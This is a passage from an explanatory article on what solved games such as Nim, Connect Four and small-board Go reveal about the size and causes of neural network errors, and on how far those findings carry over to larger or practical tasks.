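Because Go is unsolved on large boards, researchers could see that KataGo lost but couldn't compute the value gap at each of its choices. Wu says that rigorous solutions exist only for boards of about 5 × 5, and that KataGo's analysis of 7 × 7 is a strong guess. On 9 × 9, the program kept finding refutations of its own moves, so he trained a special network for several months. Its forecasts for many side lines are still around 70%, although each position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. Tseng and colleagues' transformer made its characteristic mistakes on boards as small as 11 × 11, which is still far too large to solve.

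A solved game lets researchers identify the cause of an error as well as its size, and the same cause can produce errors in other games. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. By the Sprague-Grundy theorem, every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size, provided that the player who makes the last move wins. Zhou and Riis give the example of Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game of joining dots, in which a position made of several copies of a certain figure plays exactly like Nim with that many heaps of three counters. A network that can't learn parity should therefore have trouble with large positions of this kind too, although this is inferred from the theorem rather than measured.

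The main argument against transferring results from solved games to practical decisions is that solved games tend to be small or unusually regular. A weighted sum gives the right choice in the attacker-defender game, and counting binary digits gives it in Nim. Practical decisions rarely follow such a compact rule, and they may also involve hidden information, options nobody listed in advance, or disagreement about what counts as a good result.

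Regularity can make a game easier or harder for a network. The rule for Nim is short, but it depends on parity, which is unusually hard for networks to learn. Other tasks may therefore be easier than failure in Nim suggests and harder than success in the attacker-defender game suggests.

Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, whereas Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favourable case for a defence, because the programs are far stronger than people and an attacker can make only legal moves. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended tasks. This concern is reasonable where someone has a motive to cause errors, but many tasks have no opponent, and in those tasks rare positions come up only by chance.

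The numbers themselves carry over poorly. A calibration error of 2 percentage points in Connect Four gives no estimate for a medical decision, where both the choices and the network would be different. A demonstrated cause carries over better, but only if the new task shares the conditions that produced it. Several further tests would strengthen the inference:

- Train the same kind of network on several solved games with different structures, and on increasingly large versions of each. If confidence tracks the value gap only on small boards, the result probably won't hold in a larger task.
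- Change the suspected cause in both settings. If a shortage of examples makes a policy overconfident in rare positions, adding examples should reduce its confident errors in the solved game and in the other task.
- Find parts of the unsolved task where the true values can be computed or estimated, such as chess endgames or simulated robot movements.
- Train new opponents against the finished policy, several times and with a stated amount of computing power. Their win rates show how easily someone could find a weakness, though a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none.

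The constructed Pokémon positions described earlier show why partial solutions are worth the effort. They helped reveal that Yu's program was too optimistic early in the game. The program won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets against people on a public server, so its results alone gave little sign of this problem.
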